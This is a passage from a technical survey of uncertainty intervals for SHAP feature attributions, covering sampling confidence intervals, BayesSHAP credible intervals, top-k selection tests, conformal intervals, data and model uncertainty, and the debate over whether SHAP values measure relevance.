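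For some models, Shapley values can be computed to high precision quickly without sampling. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) calculates how much each training example contributes to a prediction made by averaging the nearest examples. For a fixed number of neighbours, the time needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of training examples, and only with a power of the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Permutation sampling needs a hundred times as many draws for each extra decimal place.

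Some deterministic intervals bound how much an explanation can change when the model or its input changes, rather than the error in computing it. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) uses interval arithmetic to bound this change when the input or the weights vary within given ranges. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a tree's SHAP values could change if a few examples with unknown labels were added to its leaves. Both kinds of interval can be wide even when the original model's SHAP values are known exactly.

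## Confidence intervals for sampling error

The spread of the sampled contributions gives a rough idea of how accurate their average is. If a thousand random orders all give a feature nearly the same contribution, the average is probably close to the exact SHAP value, but it may be far off if the contributions vary widely. A confidence interval turns this spread into a range around the estimate. Users can calculate the interval from the sample alone, whereas certified bounds require the model's weights, and KernelSHAP's error bounds include quantities that users can't calculate from the sample.

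A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the exact value in 95 percent of repeated runs on the same model and input. The interval therefore estimates the absolute error of one run. Intervals for a feature's average importance across a population, such as those in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), instead reflect the uncertainty from a limited dataset, so they narrow with more data, not with more model runs.

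### The spread of the draws

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed around its expected value. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use this to put an interval around SHAP estimates. With $m$ draws whose average is $\hat\phi$ and whose standard deviation is $s$, the 95 percent interval is

$$\hat\phi\pm1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

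For feature 3 of the classifier $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$, every draw is 0 or 1 and the exact SHAP value is 5/24. The draws have a standard deviation of about 0.41, so 1,000 draws give an interval of about ±0.025 around their mean. If 208 of the draws are 1, the interval runs from 0.183 to 0.233.

Merrick and Taly give two ways to compute a confidence interval. The first method is to draw background rows at random, compute the exact baseline SHAP value for each row, and calculate the interval from those values. This is practical only with few features, because each row requires evaluating every coalition of features. The second method is to pair each random row with one or more random feature orders and treat the resulting estimate as a single draw. The spread of these draws then reflects the sampling of both rows and orders. This works only if the estimate for each row is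 unbiased and the orders are independent of the rows.

A confidence interval that leaves out the background sampling can be much too narrow. Suppose we pick 100 background rows once and then take a million draws using only those rows. The interval for feature 3 is about ±0.0008, which is correct for the SHAP value over those 100 rows. But a different 100 rows would give a different answer, so the estimate has an error of up to about 0.054 in 95 percent of cases when we use it for the distribution the rows came from.

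Confidence intervals matter because users often work with small background datasets. Merrick and Taly report that the official KernelSHAP software warns users who supply more than 100 background rows. They explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. Using 100 rows, they estimated that the hour of the day contributed −10 rentals, with an interval of −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. When they used the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1.

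The narrower interval still describes only an average. The hour had the largest contribution of any feature in more than 60 percent of the comparisons with individual background rows, but its positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled out in the average.

### Intervals for KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP computes its estimate by solving a regression, not by averaging draws, so we can't get a confidence interval from the standard deviation of the draws. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) presents two other ways to get one.

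The regression solves a set of linear equations. Their matrix records how often each pair of features appears together in the sampled coalitions, and their vector averages the coalition values. The unbiased version of KernelSHAP calculates the expected matrix exactly from the known sampling probabilities and estimates only the vector. Its estimate depends linearly on an average, so we can get its variances from the central limit theorem. But on Covert and Lee's four datasets, this version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original for the same accuracy.

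For the original version of KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee propose calculating separate estimates from small batches during the main run and using their spread to estimate the run's sampling error. Suppose a run of 10,000 coalitions consists of 20 batches of 500, and a feature's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02 across the batches. If the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the standard deviation for the whole run is $0.02\sqrt{500/10{,}000}$, or about 0.0045. Covert and Lee observed this inverse relationship in experiments but could not prove it.

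The variances also determine when sampling stops. By default, it stops when the largest standard deviation is below 1 percent of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. In the three-feature example, the gap is 1/8, so the standard deviation has to fall below 0.00125. If it is ten times too large, the run needs about a hundred times as many samples in total as it has taken so far.

In 2025, *Shapley Values* confirmed the assumed rate with a limit theorem. We can estimate the variances in the theorem's formula from the same coalitions we use to estimate the SHAP values. In a test with four features, the spread predicted by the formula closely matched the spread across 1,000 simulated runs, even with only 256 coalitions per run.

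The paper also shows that the original KernelSHAP is, strictly speaking, biased, which Covert and Lee had left as an open question. The bias arises because the sampled coalitions sometimes don't determine a unique answer. For instance, a sample that contains only {1} doesn't determine how to divide the remaining credit between features 2 and 3. In Covert and Lee's experiments, however, nearly all of the error came from variance rather than bias.

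Paired sampling requires a different interval calculation because the two samples in a pair are not independent. In permutation sampling, a pair is an order of the features and its reverse, and the interval should use the spread of the pair averages. For the baseline SHAP value of feature 3 with an all-zeros reference, the correct interval with 500 pairs is about ±0.021. Treating the 1,000 orders as independent gives ±0.029, which is unnecessarily wide.

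If features interact only two at a time, every pair of orders gives the same average. *Shapley Values* proves that a single pair of orders then yields the exact SHAP values, so a zero-width confidence interval is correct.

### Credible intervals and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, take a Bayesian approach. Their method, BayesSHAP, assumes that each coalition's value is an additive function of its members plus random noise:

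$$v(S)-v(\text{none})=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i+\epsilon_S,\qquad \epsilon_S\sim\mathcal N\Big(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{w_S}\Big)$$

Here $w_S$ is the coalition's weight in KernelSHAP's regression. BayesSHAP starts from a prior distribution for the SHAP values and for $\sigma^2$, and updates it with the sampled coalition values. This gives a posterior distribution for each SHAP value, and its middle 95 percent is a credible interval.

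A 95 percent credible interval contains the SHAP value with probability 95 percent if the prior and the noise model are right. For a confidence interval, 95 percent is how often the procedure produces a range containing the SHAP value over repeated runs, not the probability that the range from one particular run contains it. The two intervals can be almost identical numerically, but a credible interval may not have 95 percent coverage when its assumptions are wrong.

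Slack and colleagues use the posterior to predict how many more samples a user needs. After a pilot of $S_0$ coalitions with an average weighted squared misfit of $s^2$ and an average weight of $\bar w$, the additional number for a 95 percent interval is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar w\,(W/1.96)^2}-S_0.$$

The factor of 4 comes from assuming that each feature is present in a random half of the sampled coalitions. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. If a pilot of 200 coalitions gives $s^2/\bar w=0.04$, an interval of ±0.02 requires about 1,340 more coalitions, and ±0.01 requires about 5,950. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the predicted number of coalitions ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the desired precision, so a fixed number would be too many for some images and too few for others.

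BayesSHAP's noise model is never literally true. In baseline SHAP, the coalition values have no noise, because running the model twice on the same coalition gives the same value. BayesSHAP treats the part of these values that an additive function can't fit as noise. A poor fit can make the interval wrong, but it doesn't by itself make the estimates wrong, since KernelSHAP's weighted regression over all coalitions gives the exact SHAP values however badly it fits.

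In the three-feature example, all six coalitions have the same weight, so the noise model assumes equal variance for all of them. But the additive function's error on {1, 2} is five times its error on {1}. If we sample many coalitions and calculate KernelSHAP intervals under the equal-variance assumption, the nominal 95 percent interval for feature 3 contains its exact value only about 87 percent of the time. The intervals for features 1 and 2 are too wide and contain the exact values more than 98 percent of the time. The variance formula in *Shapley Values* avoids this problem because it uses each coalition's own squared error.

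A misspecified regression can also centre the interval on the wrong number. For example, if we draw coalitions by flipping a coin for each feature, weight them equally and fit an unconstrained intercept, the coefficients converge to Banzhaf values. Feature 3 then gets 7/32 instead of its SHAP value, 5/24. More samples narrow the interval around 7/32 until it excludes 5/24. BayesSHAP's prior causes a milder bias by pulling the estimates toward zero. With 100 coin-flip coalitions of weight 1, it shrinks the differences between features by about 4 percent, and the effect fades as the sample grows.

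### Rare effects

By the central limit theorem, the normal approximation becomes accurate as the number of draws grows, but the theorem doesn't specify how many draws are enough. Suppose a feature switches the output from 0 to 1 in one out of 1,000 draws on average and otherwise has no effect. Its SHAP value is 0.001. The probability that none of 1,000 draws shows the effect is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. In that case every draw is 0, so the sample standard deviation is 0 and the interval contains only 0. The nominal 95 percent interval therefore contains the exact value only about 63 percent of the time.

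A zero-width interval can be wrong without anything in the sample showing it. It looks the same as the correct interval for a feature the model ignores, or the correct intervals that paired sampling produces when features interact only in pairs.

Hoeffding's bound does not have this problem, because it uses the known range of the draws instead of their observed spread. It holds for any number of draws fixed in advance. Other intervals also hold at every sample size and are often narrower. In 2009, Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved a bound that combines the observed variance with the known range. When all draws are 0 or 1, we can use the exact binomial interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

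| 95 percent interval from 1,000 draws of 0 or 1 | If 208 draws are 1 | If no draw is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | ±0.025 | ±0 |
| Hoeffding | ±0.043 | ±0.043 |
| Maurer and Pontil | ±0.048 | ±0.010 |
| Exact binomial | about ±0.026 | 0 to 0.0037 |

For a classifier, missing a SHAP value of 0.001 is a small absolute error, but such errors matter more when many features share a prediction. If 1,000 features each have a baseline SHAP value of 0.001 and exactly one of them switches the output in each order, then sampling 1,000 orders leaves about 368 features with an estimate of zero and a zero-width interval. Missing a rare effect also matters more when the output has no natural limit. In a house-price model, a feature that adds 500,000 dollars in an average of one draw out of 1,000, and nothing in the others, has a SHAP value of 500 dollars. More than a third of runs of 1,000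 draws would give an estimate of exactly zero.

Rare effects also explain why such intervals can't provide the guarantee on relative error that the hardness proofs rule out. For the OR of 31 coin-flip features, practically every run gives an estimate of zero with no uncertainty. An interval well away from zero does limit the relative error for that run. For example, if the interval from 0.183 to 0.233 contains the exact value, the estimate 0.208 has a relative error below 14 percent. But nobody can guarantee in advance that a run of reasonable length will produce such an interval.

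### Many features at once

If an explanation has 30 features with independent 95 percent intervals, the chance that all 30 contain their exact values is only 21 percent. Dividing each interval's failure probability by 30 raises that chance to at least 95 percent, but it also raises the factor 1.96 to 3.14, which makes the intervals 60 percent wider. With 1,000 features, the factor is still only about 4.06, but it relies on the normal approximation for events with a probability of 1 in 20,000, where the approximation is least reliable.

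This correction does not account for how the estimates depend on one another. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which covers importance across a population, describes a sharper correction based on the joint normal distribution of all the estimates. The limit theorem in *Shapley Values* gives such a joint distribution for KernelSHAP.

### Finding the top features

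Many users only want to know which features matter most. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of lenders in the United States, who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Its method looks for a set of $k$ features whose SHAP values are all at least the $k$-th highest value minus a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The method calculates an interval for every feature and provisionally selects the $k$ features with the highest estimates. It then compares the lowest lower bound among the selected features with the highest upper bound among the rest. Sampling stops if that upper bound exceeds the lower bound by at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the method takes more draws for just those two features, so it takes few draws for features that are clearly in or out of the top $k$. It needed about 28,000 model runs on average to find the top four of 61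 features in a German credit dataset, compared with 398,000 for sampling until every interval was narrow.

Kariyappa and colleagues state a failure probability of one in a million, but their proof doesn't guarantee it. The proof adapts an earlier one, replacing intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality with intervals based on the central limit theorem. With 61 features, each interval can have a failure probability of only about one in 60 million, and the normal approximation can't guarantee this for a finite sample. The method also recalculates the intervals after every round without correcting for the repeated checks.

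A rare effect can also cause a permanent error in the method's results. Suppose the first round has 100 draws per feature, and one feature switches the output in 1 percent of draws. With probability 37 percent, all 100 draws miss the effect, and the feature's first interval has zero width at zero. As long as another unselected feature's interval has a higher upper end, the method does not sample the first feature again.

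In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test whether an observed ranking is correct. The feature with the highest estimate may have come first by luck, so their test measures how surprising its lead is, given that it came first. If the test succeeds, they repeat it for second place, and so on until it fails. The result is a number of top ranks that are all correct with a stated probability. Another version tests whether the top $K$ features are the right set, whatever their order.

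When only the runner-up is close, the test at the 5 percent level requires a lead of 1.96 standard errors. If $\Delta$ is the gap between two features' estimates and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of their draws, the number of draws each needs is about

$$m=\Big(\frac{1.96}{\Delta}\Big)^2\big(s_1^2+s_2^2\big).$$

In the three-feature example, about 60 draws per feature are typically enough to separate feature 3 from feature 1. Features 1 and 2 have equal SHAP values, so no number of draws can establish an order. If their values differed by 0.001, establishing one would take about 590,000 draws per feature.

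These tests may be inconclusive, so they don't contradict the proof that comparing two SHAP values is hard in general. That proof involves values so close together that telling them apart by sampling would take on the order of $10^{64}$ draws.

Undecided cases are common in practice. For more than a quarter of the inputs in the German credit data, Goldwasser and Hooker could not confirm even the top-ranked feature at the 5 percent level.

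An ordinary test is invalid if sampling continues until it succeeds. If two features are tied, checking at the 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches falsely finds a difference about 19 percent of the time. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, which allows checking after any number of draws but requires stronger evidence. StableSHAP discards the draws for an undecided pair, uses the formula above to choose a new sample size, and samples both features again.

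Each StableSHAP test uses fresh draws, so it is independent of the previous ones, but every repeat adds another chance of a false result. In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, the highest error rates just reached the permitted 10 and 20 percent. Their theory assumes that the estimates are independent and normally distributed with known variances. KernelSHAP estimates aren't independent, because they all come from the same coalitions, but the tests' error rates still stayed within the limits.

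### Conformal intervals for learned estimators

Some estimators train a second model on many existing explanations to predict SHAP values directly. This model does no sampling when it explains an input, so running it again gives the same answer and leaves no spread from which to build a confidence interval.

In *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023) train a model to imitate TreeSHAP. They run both on held-out calibration inputs and record the absolute difference between the two values for each feature. With 999 calibration inputs, the 950th smallest difference for a feature becomes the distance from its predicted value to each end of a 95 percent interval.

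The guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. If we sort all 1,000 errors by size, the new error is then equally likely to be in any position, so it is among the 950 smallest with probability at least 95 percent. This holds for any sample size, any distribution of errors and any learned model, although a bad model produces wide intervals.

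Exchangeability fails if the inputs change over time, for example when a bank calibrates on applicants from a boom and explains decisions made in a recession. It also fails when users select which inputs to explain. A bank might calibrate on all applicants but explain only rejections, which make up 20 percent of them. If the intervals miss for 5 percent of applicants, those applicants could all be among the rejected, and the intervals would then be right for only 75 percent of the people who receive them. This is possible because the guarantee holds on average over inputs, whereas the guarantee for an interval from random orders holds for each input.

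Calibration also requires correct SHAP values for hundreds of inputs. These are easy to compute for trees, but for a large neural network they are usually estimates too. The interval then covers the slow estimator's output rather than the exact SHAP value. If certified bounds show that every calibration value is within 0.01 of the exact one, widening the interval by 0.01 at each end restores the guarantee for exact values.

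The gain in speed can be small. On 30 datasets, the learned models with fixed-width intervals were significantly faster than TreeSHAP, but versions that adapted the width to each input by looking up its nearest neighbours were significantly slower.

These intervals control the error for each feature separately. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) instead predicts how similar a whole approximate explanation is to the true one and gives an interval for that similarity. A user can then reject an explanation that scores too low. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) uses the upper ends of conformal intervals to choose which kinds of input data a model should use.

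*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) applies conformal prediction to the Shapley values themselves instead of to their estimation errors. Its intervals give the range in which a feature's Shapley value for a new input will probably fall. Such an interval can be wide even if every SHAP value is exact, because the feature can matter more for some inputs than for others.

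## Intervals for uncertainty about the data and the model

As the number of draws grows, confidence intervals for sampling error shrink toward the exact SHAP value for one assumed data distribution and one trained model. Both the distribution and the model usually come from a limited dataset. Another dataset from the same population would give different averages over the missing features, and training on it would produce a different model. Taking more draws or using an exact algorithm does not reduce this uncertainty about the data and the model.

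For the classifier $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$ and the input $(1,1,1)$, the exact SHAP value of feature 3 is 5/24, or about 0.208, if each feature equals 1 with probability 1/2. Suppose we know the probability that $x_2=1$ only from a dataset of 100 rows, 50 of which have $x_2=1$. A 95 percent confidence interval for that probability runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, and every probability in that range gives a different exact SHAP value.

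### Ranges for the data distribution

*The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) derives intervals for SHAP values from lower and upper limits on each feature's probability of being 1, assuming that the features are binary and independent. A feature's interval runs from the smallest to the largest SHAP value that any combination of probabilities within these limits can produce.

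If $p_2$ is the probability that $x_2=1$ and the other two features remain fair coin flips, the SHAP values in the example are

$$\phi_1=\frac{1+2p_2}{24},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{1-p_2}{6},\qquad \phi_3=\frac{7-4p_2}{24}.$$

As $x_2=1$ becomes more common, we learn less from seeing it, so feature 2's value falls. Feature 1's value rises because feature 1 can only help when $x_2$ is also 1.

| Feature | All probabilities 0.5 | $p_2$ from 0.4 to 0.6 | All three from 0.4 to 0.6 |
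|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.075 to 0.092 | 0.048 to 0.132 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.067 to 0.100 | 0.048 to 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.192 to 0.225 | 0.139 to 0.288 |

Feature 3 has the highest SHAP value throughout, while the order of features 1 and 2 depends on whether $p_2$ is above or below one half.

Two features' intervals can overlap even when their ranking is certain. If only the probability of feature 3 varies, from 0.2 to 0.8, feature 1's interval is 0.033 to 0.133 and feature 3's is 0.083 to 0.333. These intervals overlap, but feature 3's SHAP value is exactly 2.5 times feature 1's at every probability in the range. To compare two features, we have to find the range of the difference between their SHAP values, with both values computed under the same distribution.

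The formulas above are linear in $p_2$. Cifuentes and colleagues show that the SHAP value always changes linearly when we change one probability and keep the others fixed. Its maximum and minimum over the region are therefore at corners, where every probability is at one of its two limits. With 8 features there are 256 corners, and we can compute the SHAP values at all of them, but with 30 features there are more than a billion.

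For decision trees, computing the SHAP value at any one corner takes polynomial time, because the features are independent. But Cifuentes and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether the SHAP value reaches a given threshold anywhere in the region. The problem is in NP because a corner where the value reaches the threshold proves the answer is yes.

The hardness proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some set of at most $k$ nodes in a graph touches every edge. In a path of three nodes, the middle node is enough, while a triangle needs two. Each node becomes a feature whose probability can range from 0 to 1, and the nodes with probability 0 form the chosen set. Cifuentes and colleagues construct a decision tree in which each edge that the chosen set doesn't touch lowers the SHAP value of one additional feature by a large amount, and each chosen node lowers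 it by a small amount. This SHAP value reaches a set threshold only if the chosen set touches every edge and has at most $k$ nodes.

For decision trees, deciding whether a SHAP value can be positive for one distribution in the region and negative for another is also NP-complete, as is deciding whether it can be zero. Deciding whether one feature's SHAP value is at least as high as another's for every distribution in the region is coNP-complete.

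Cifuentes and colleagues tested the framework on the California Housing data, which has 20,640 rows and eight features. They converted every feature to 0 or 1, trained a decision tree to predict whether a house price was above average, and explained 20 of its predictions. To get a range for each probability, they drew five samples of the data and took the median proportion plus or minus one standard deviation.

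With samples of 0.4 percent of the data, or about 83 rows, proximity to the ocean and the area's median income were certain to be the two most important features for one house. Their order was uncertain because income came first at 4 of the 256 corners. With samples of 6.4 percent, proximity to the ocean was certain to come first for this house. At that sample size, the top three features or their order still depended on the distribution for 4 of the 20 houses. The full ranking remained uncertain for 10 houses with samples of 12.8 percent.

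These intervals have no stated coverage, because the ranges they come from have none. To get 95 percent coverage, we can use a confidence interval for each probability and divide the 5 percent failure probability among the features, as we do when estimating several SHAP values at once. This works only if the features are independent.

In the population where the second feature copies the first, feature 3's conditional SHAP value is 0.083, well below the table's interval of 0.139 to 0.288, even though each feature is still 1 half the time. Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge that the housing features are probably dependent, and suggest adding known constraints between features as a next step. More general distributions would be harder, because computing even one conditional SHAP value can be intractable under a naive Bayes distribution.

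### Uncertain leaf values in trees

The model is a second source of uncertainty. For a yes/no outcome, each leaf of a decision tree typically outputs the share of its training examples that are yes. If 2 of a leaf's 5 examples are yes, it outputs 0.4, but two more examples could lower that to about 0.29 or raise it to about 0.57.

Zhu and colleagues compute how far such changes could move a SHAP value. The user chooses a number $s$ of extra examples with unknown labels, and the tree's splits stay fixed. A leaf with $n$ yes examples out of $N$ that receives $m$ of the extra examples has an output between

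$$\frac{n}{N+m}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n+m}{N+m}.$$

With the splits and the background distribution fixed, a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. Finding its lowest value therefore means deciding which leaves should receive the extra examples and how to label them. Zhu and colleagues place the examples one at a time, each in the leaf where it lowers the SHAP value most. This gives the true minimum because each further example in the same leaf has a smaller effect than the one before. They find the maximum the same way.

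As an example, we write the three-feature classifier as a tree trained on 80 rows, ten for each possible input. Let $w_A$ be the output of the leaf for $x_3=1$, which has 40 rows. When $x_3=0$, the leaf for $x_1=x_2=1$ has 10 rows and the output $w_B$, the leaf for $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ has 10 rows and the output $w_C$, and the leaf for $x_1=0$ has 20 rows and the output $w_D$. For the input $(1,1,1)$,

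$$\phi_3=\frac{12w_A-7w_B-2w_C-3w_D}{24}.$$

The trained outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which give the earlier value of 5/24, or about 0.208. With two extra examples, the lowest possible value is 0.185, when both land in leaf A and are labelled no, and the highest is 0.257, when both land in leaf B and are labelled no. The interval extends further upward than downward because leaf B has a quarter as many rows as leaf A.

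Zhu and colleagues call this the pessimistic version. In another version, the extra examples fall into the leaves at random, and the method averages the resulting limits, which gives narrower intervals. For one patient whom a tree classified as not diabetic, the SHAP values of blood glucose and body mass index had magnitudes of 0.137 and 0.130. With $s=2$, their pessimistic intervals, 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135, overlapped, so they didn't establish which feature mattered more. Both intervals were entirely above the one for age, 0.053 to 0.073. The averaged intervals for glucose and body mass index did not overlap.

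As with the data distribution, overlapping intervals alone don't determine how two features rank. The same method can directly bound the difference between their SHAP values, because that difference is also a weighted sum of leaf outputs. Zhu and colleagues describe this test, but in their experiments they simply compare the intervals.

We choose $s$ according to how large a disturbance the explanation should withstand, so these intervals don't have a coverage probability either. Zhu and colleagues retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the training data with repeats, and checked whether the features with the widest intervals were also those whose SHAP values varied most between the retrained models. Across four datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The correlation is probably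 lower for single trees because retraining one often changes its splits, while the intervals are calculated with the splits held fixed.

A high rank correlation shows that the method can identify the less stable features, but not that the intervals are wide enough to contain the SHAP values of a retrained model. For forests, the method also allows combinations of leaves that no input can reach, so its intervals may be wider than the stated disturbance requires.

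### Explaining the population instead of the model

The methods so far start from a trained model and ask how its SHAP values might change. Another approach treats the trained model as an imperfect estimate of the regression function

$$\mu_0(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x],$$

the average outcome among all members of the population with the features $x$. No other function of the features predicts the outcome with a smaller average squared error. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* aims at the interventional SHAP values of this function.

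The SHAP values of the model and of the regression function can differ even with unlimited computing power. Suppose income affects loan defaults, but a bank's model doesn't use it. Income's SHAP value is then zero for the model but generally nonzero for the regression function. A rejected applicant who wants to know how the bank reached its decision needs the model's value, while an economist studying what predicts defaults needs the regression function's. Even a very precise interval for the model's value would be of little use to the economist.

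Estimating the regression function's SHAP values is harder because we can't evaluate that function on chosen inputs. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* proposes learning them directly by minimizing a loss that corrects for errors in the estimated regression function. With this correction, small errors in that estimate have only a second-order effect on the learned SHAP values. The paper also cites a method by Miftachov and others that gives intervals for the SHAP values at a single input by kernel smoothing, which averages over nearby data points. That method requires the SHAP values to vary smoothly with the input, and its error shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows.

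### Averages across a population

Users often summarize a feature's importance by averaging the absolute or squared SHAP values over many inputs. In the three-feature example with fair coin flips, the mean absolute SHAP value is 1/8 for features 1 and 2 and 3/8 for feature 3. The paper constructs confidence intervals for

$$\theta_p=\mathbb{E}\,|\phi(X)|^p,\qquad p\ge1,$$

which includes the mean absolute value ($p=1$) and the mean square ($p=2$).

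Averaging the estimated values without correcting them does not give a valid interval, because errors in the estimates carry over to the average. Suppose the true SHAP value for some input is $\phi=0.2$ and the estimate is $\hat\phi=0.25$. Squaring the estimate gives 0.0625 instead of 0.04. The paper's method adds a correction, which for squares is on average $2\hat\phi(\phi-\hat\phi)$. Here that is −0.025, which brings the result to 0.0375. The remaining error is −0.0025, which is minus the square of the 0.05 error in $\hat\phi$.

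The true $\phi$ in this correction is unknown, so the method replaces it with a quantity computed from a pair of data points and the estimated regression function. A second correction accounts for errors in that function. The method then averages over all pairs in the dataset.

Because the remaining errors are squares or products, the estimates can converge more slowly. For the mean square, the error of the estimated SHAP values only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, whereas the uncorrected average requires it to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 examples, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Flexible learning methods can often reach the first rate but generally not the second.

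The mean absolute value, the more common summary, is harder to handle because the absolute value has a corner at zero, and many people in a population may have a SHAP value of exactly zero for some feature. The method replaces $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$, which gets closer to $|\phi|$ as $\beta$ increases with the size of the dataset. This requires a limit on how many nonzero SHAP values are close to zero. If their density there is bounded, the error of the estimated SHAP values has to shrink faster than about $n^{-3/8}$, which is about 0.03 with $n = 10{,}000$ examples.

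Both results also assume bounded outcomes, independent examples and separate data for the preliminary estimates. In addition, the artificial inputs that interventional SHAP creates by combining the features of two individuals must not be too rare in the real data. This assumption fails in the population where the second feature copies the first, because interventional SHAP requires the average outcome for $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and that combination never occurs there.

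If a feature has no effect on the regression function, its SHAP values are all zero and the usual normal approximation fails. The paper therefore sets a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary.

These intervals are asymptotic, meaning their coverage approaches 95 percent as the dataset grows, but the theorems don't give the number of examples needed to get close. The intervals also require the preliminary estimates to improve quickly enough with more data, which a user can't verify from a dataset of fixed size.

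### The dispute over what SHAP values measure

All of these intervals are useful only if SHAP values are worth knowing. João Marques-Silva and co-authors have argued since 2023 that even exact SHAP values can be misleading. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it outputs −1/2 if $x_2=0$ and 3/2 if $x_2=1$.

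To explain the output of 1 for the input $(1,1)$, we need four coalition values: 3/4 with nothing known, 1 with feature 1 known, 5/4 with feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Revealing feature 1 first raises the expected output by 1/4, and revealing it second lowers the expected output by 1/4. Feature 1's SHAP value is the average of these changes, 0, while feature 2's is 1/4. But when $x_1=1$, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2.

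Critics judge SHAP values by a logical standard. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. In the example, feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not.

In a 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva reports how often the two standards conflict across all 65,536 yes/no functions of four binary features. An irrelevant feature has a nonzero SHAP value for at least one input in 99.7 percent of the functions, and it outranks a relevant feature for at least one input in 62 percent. These percentages overstate how common the more serious conflicts are, because a function counts even if the conflict occurs for only one of its 16 inputs. Among the roughly one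 million combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 105,000, or 10 percent, and has the largest SHAP value in fewer than 0.2 percent.

The mildest kind of conflict also occurs in the three-feature classifier. For the input $(1,1,0)$, the values of features 1 and 2 guarantee a yes, so feature 3 is irrelevant. Its SHAP value is still −5/24, because learning that $x_3=0$ makes a yes less likely unless we already know both other features.

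The proposed correction keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. A coalition has the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets a score of 0. For the three-feature classifier and the input $(1,1,0)$, the corrected scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) connects this approach to the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures the power of voters.

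The corrected scores can't be negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. For a model that predicts house prices, the user must also choose how large a price difference counts as a change in the prediction. Computing the scores exactly is still #P-hard for some simple classifiers, such as the weighted majority vote, where the sufficient sets for the all-ones input are exactly the winning coalitions.

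Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, uses permutation sampling to estimate the corrected scores. For complex models, it checks whether a coalition is sufficient only on a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample could still change the prediction. They compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with those of the standard SHAP software on 11 datasets and reported "essentially no correlation", but the results varied by dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement between the top features was 0 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for one tabular dataset, but 0.70 and 0.84 for two others. Low agreement shows that the choice of score matters in practice, but it doesn't show which score is better.

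*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that the main defence of SHAP is that attribution and relevance are different measures of importance. The paper finds no meaning that SHAP values could have in such cases without misleading people. It also points to an influential 2010 paper that justified Shapley values by promising a contribution of zero to any feature without influence on the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues quote a second defence, that SHAP has proved effective in practice and contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. They respond that popularity can't establish rigour.

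The first defence is stronger. The Shapley value's zero rule covers features that never change a coalition's value, and feature 2 in the two-feature example does change one, from 3/4 to 5/4. SHAP correctly divides the gap between the prediction and the average prediction among the features here. However, many users take a SHAP value of zero to mean that the feature didn't matter, which is false for feature 1. Someone who wants to know what would have changed the output needs the logical standard.

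Intervals can't resolve this disagreement. If the probability that $x_2=1$ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the SHAP interval in the two-feature example is −0.05 to 0.05 for feature 1 and 0.2 to 0.3 for feature 2. The intervals don't overlap, so feature 2 always has the higher SHAP value, even though feature 1 alone guarantees the output.

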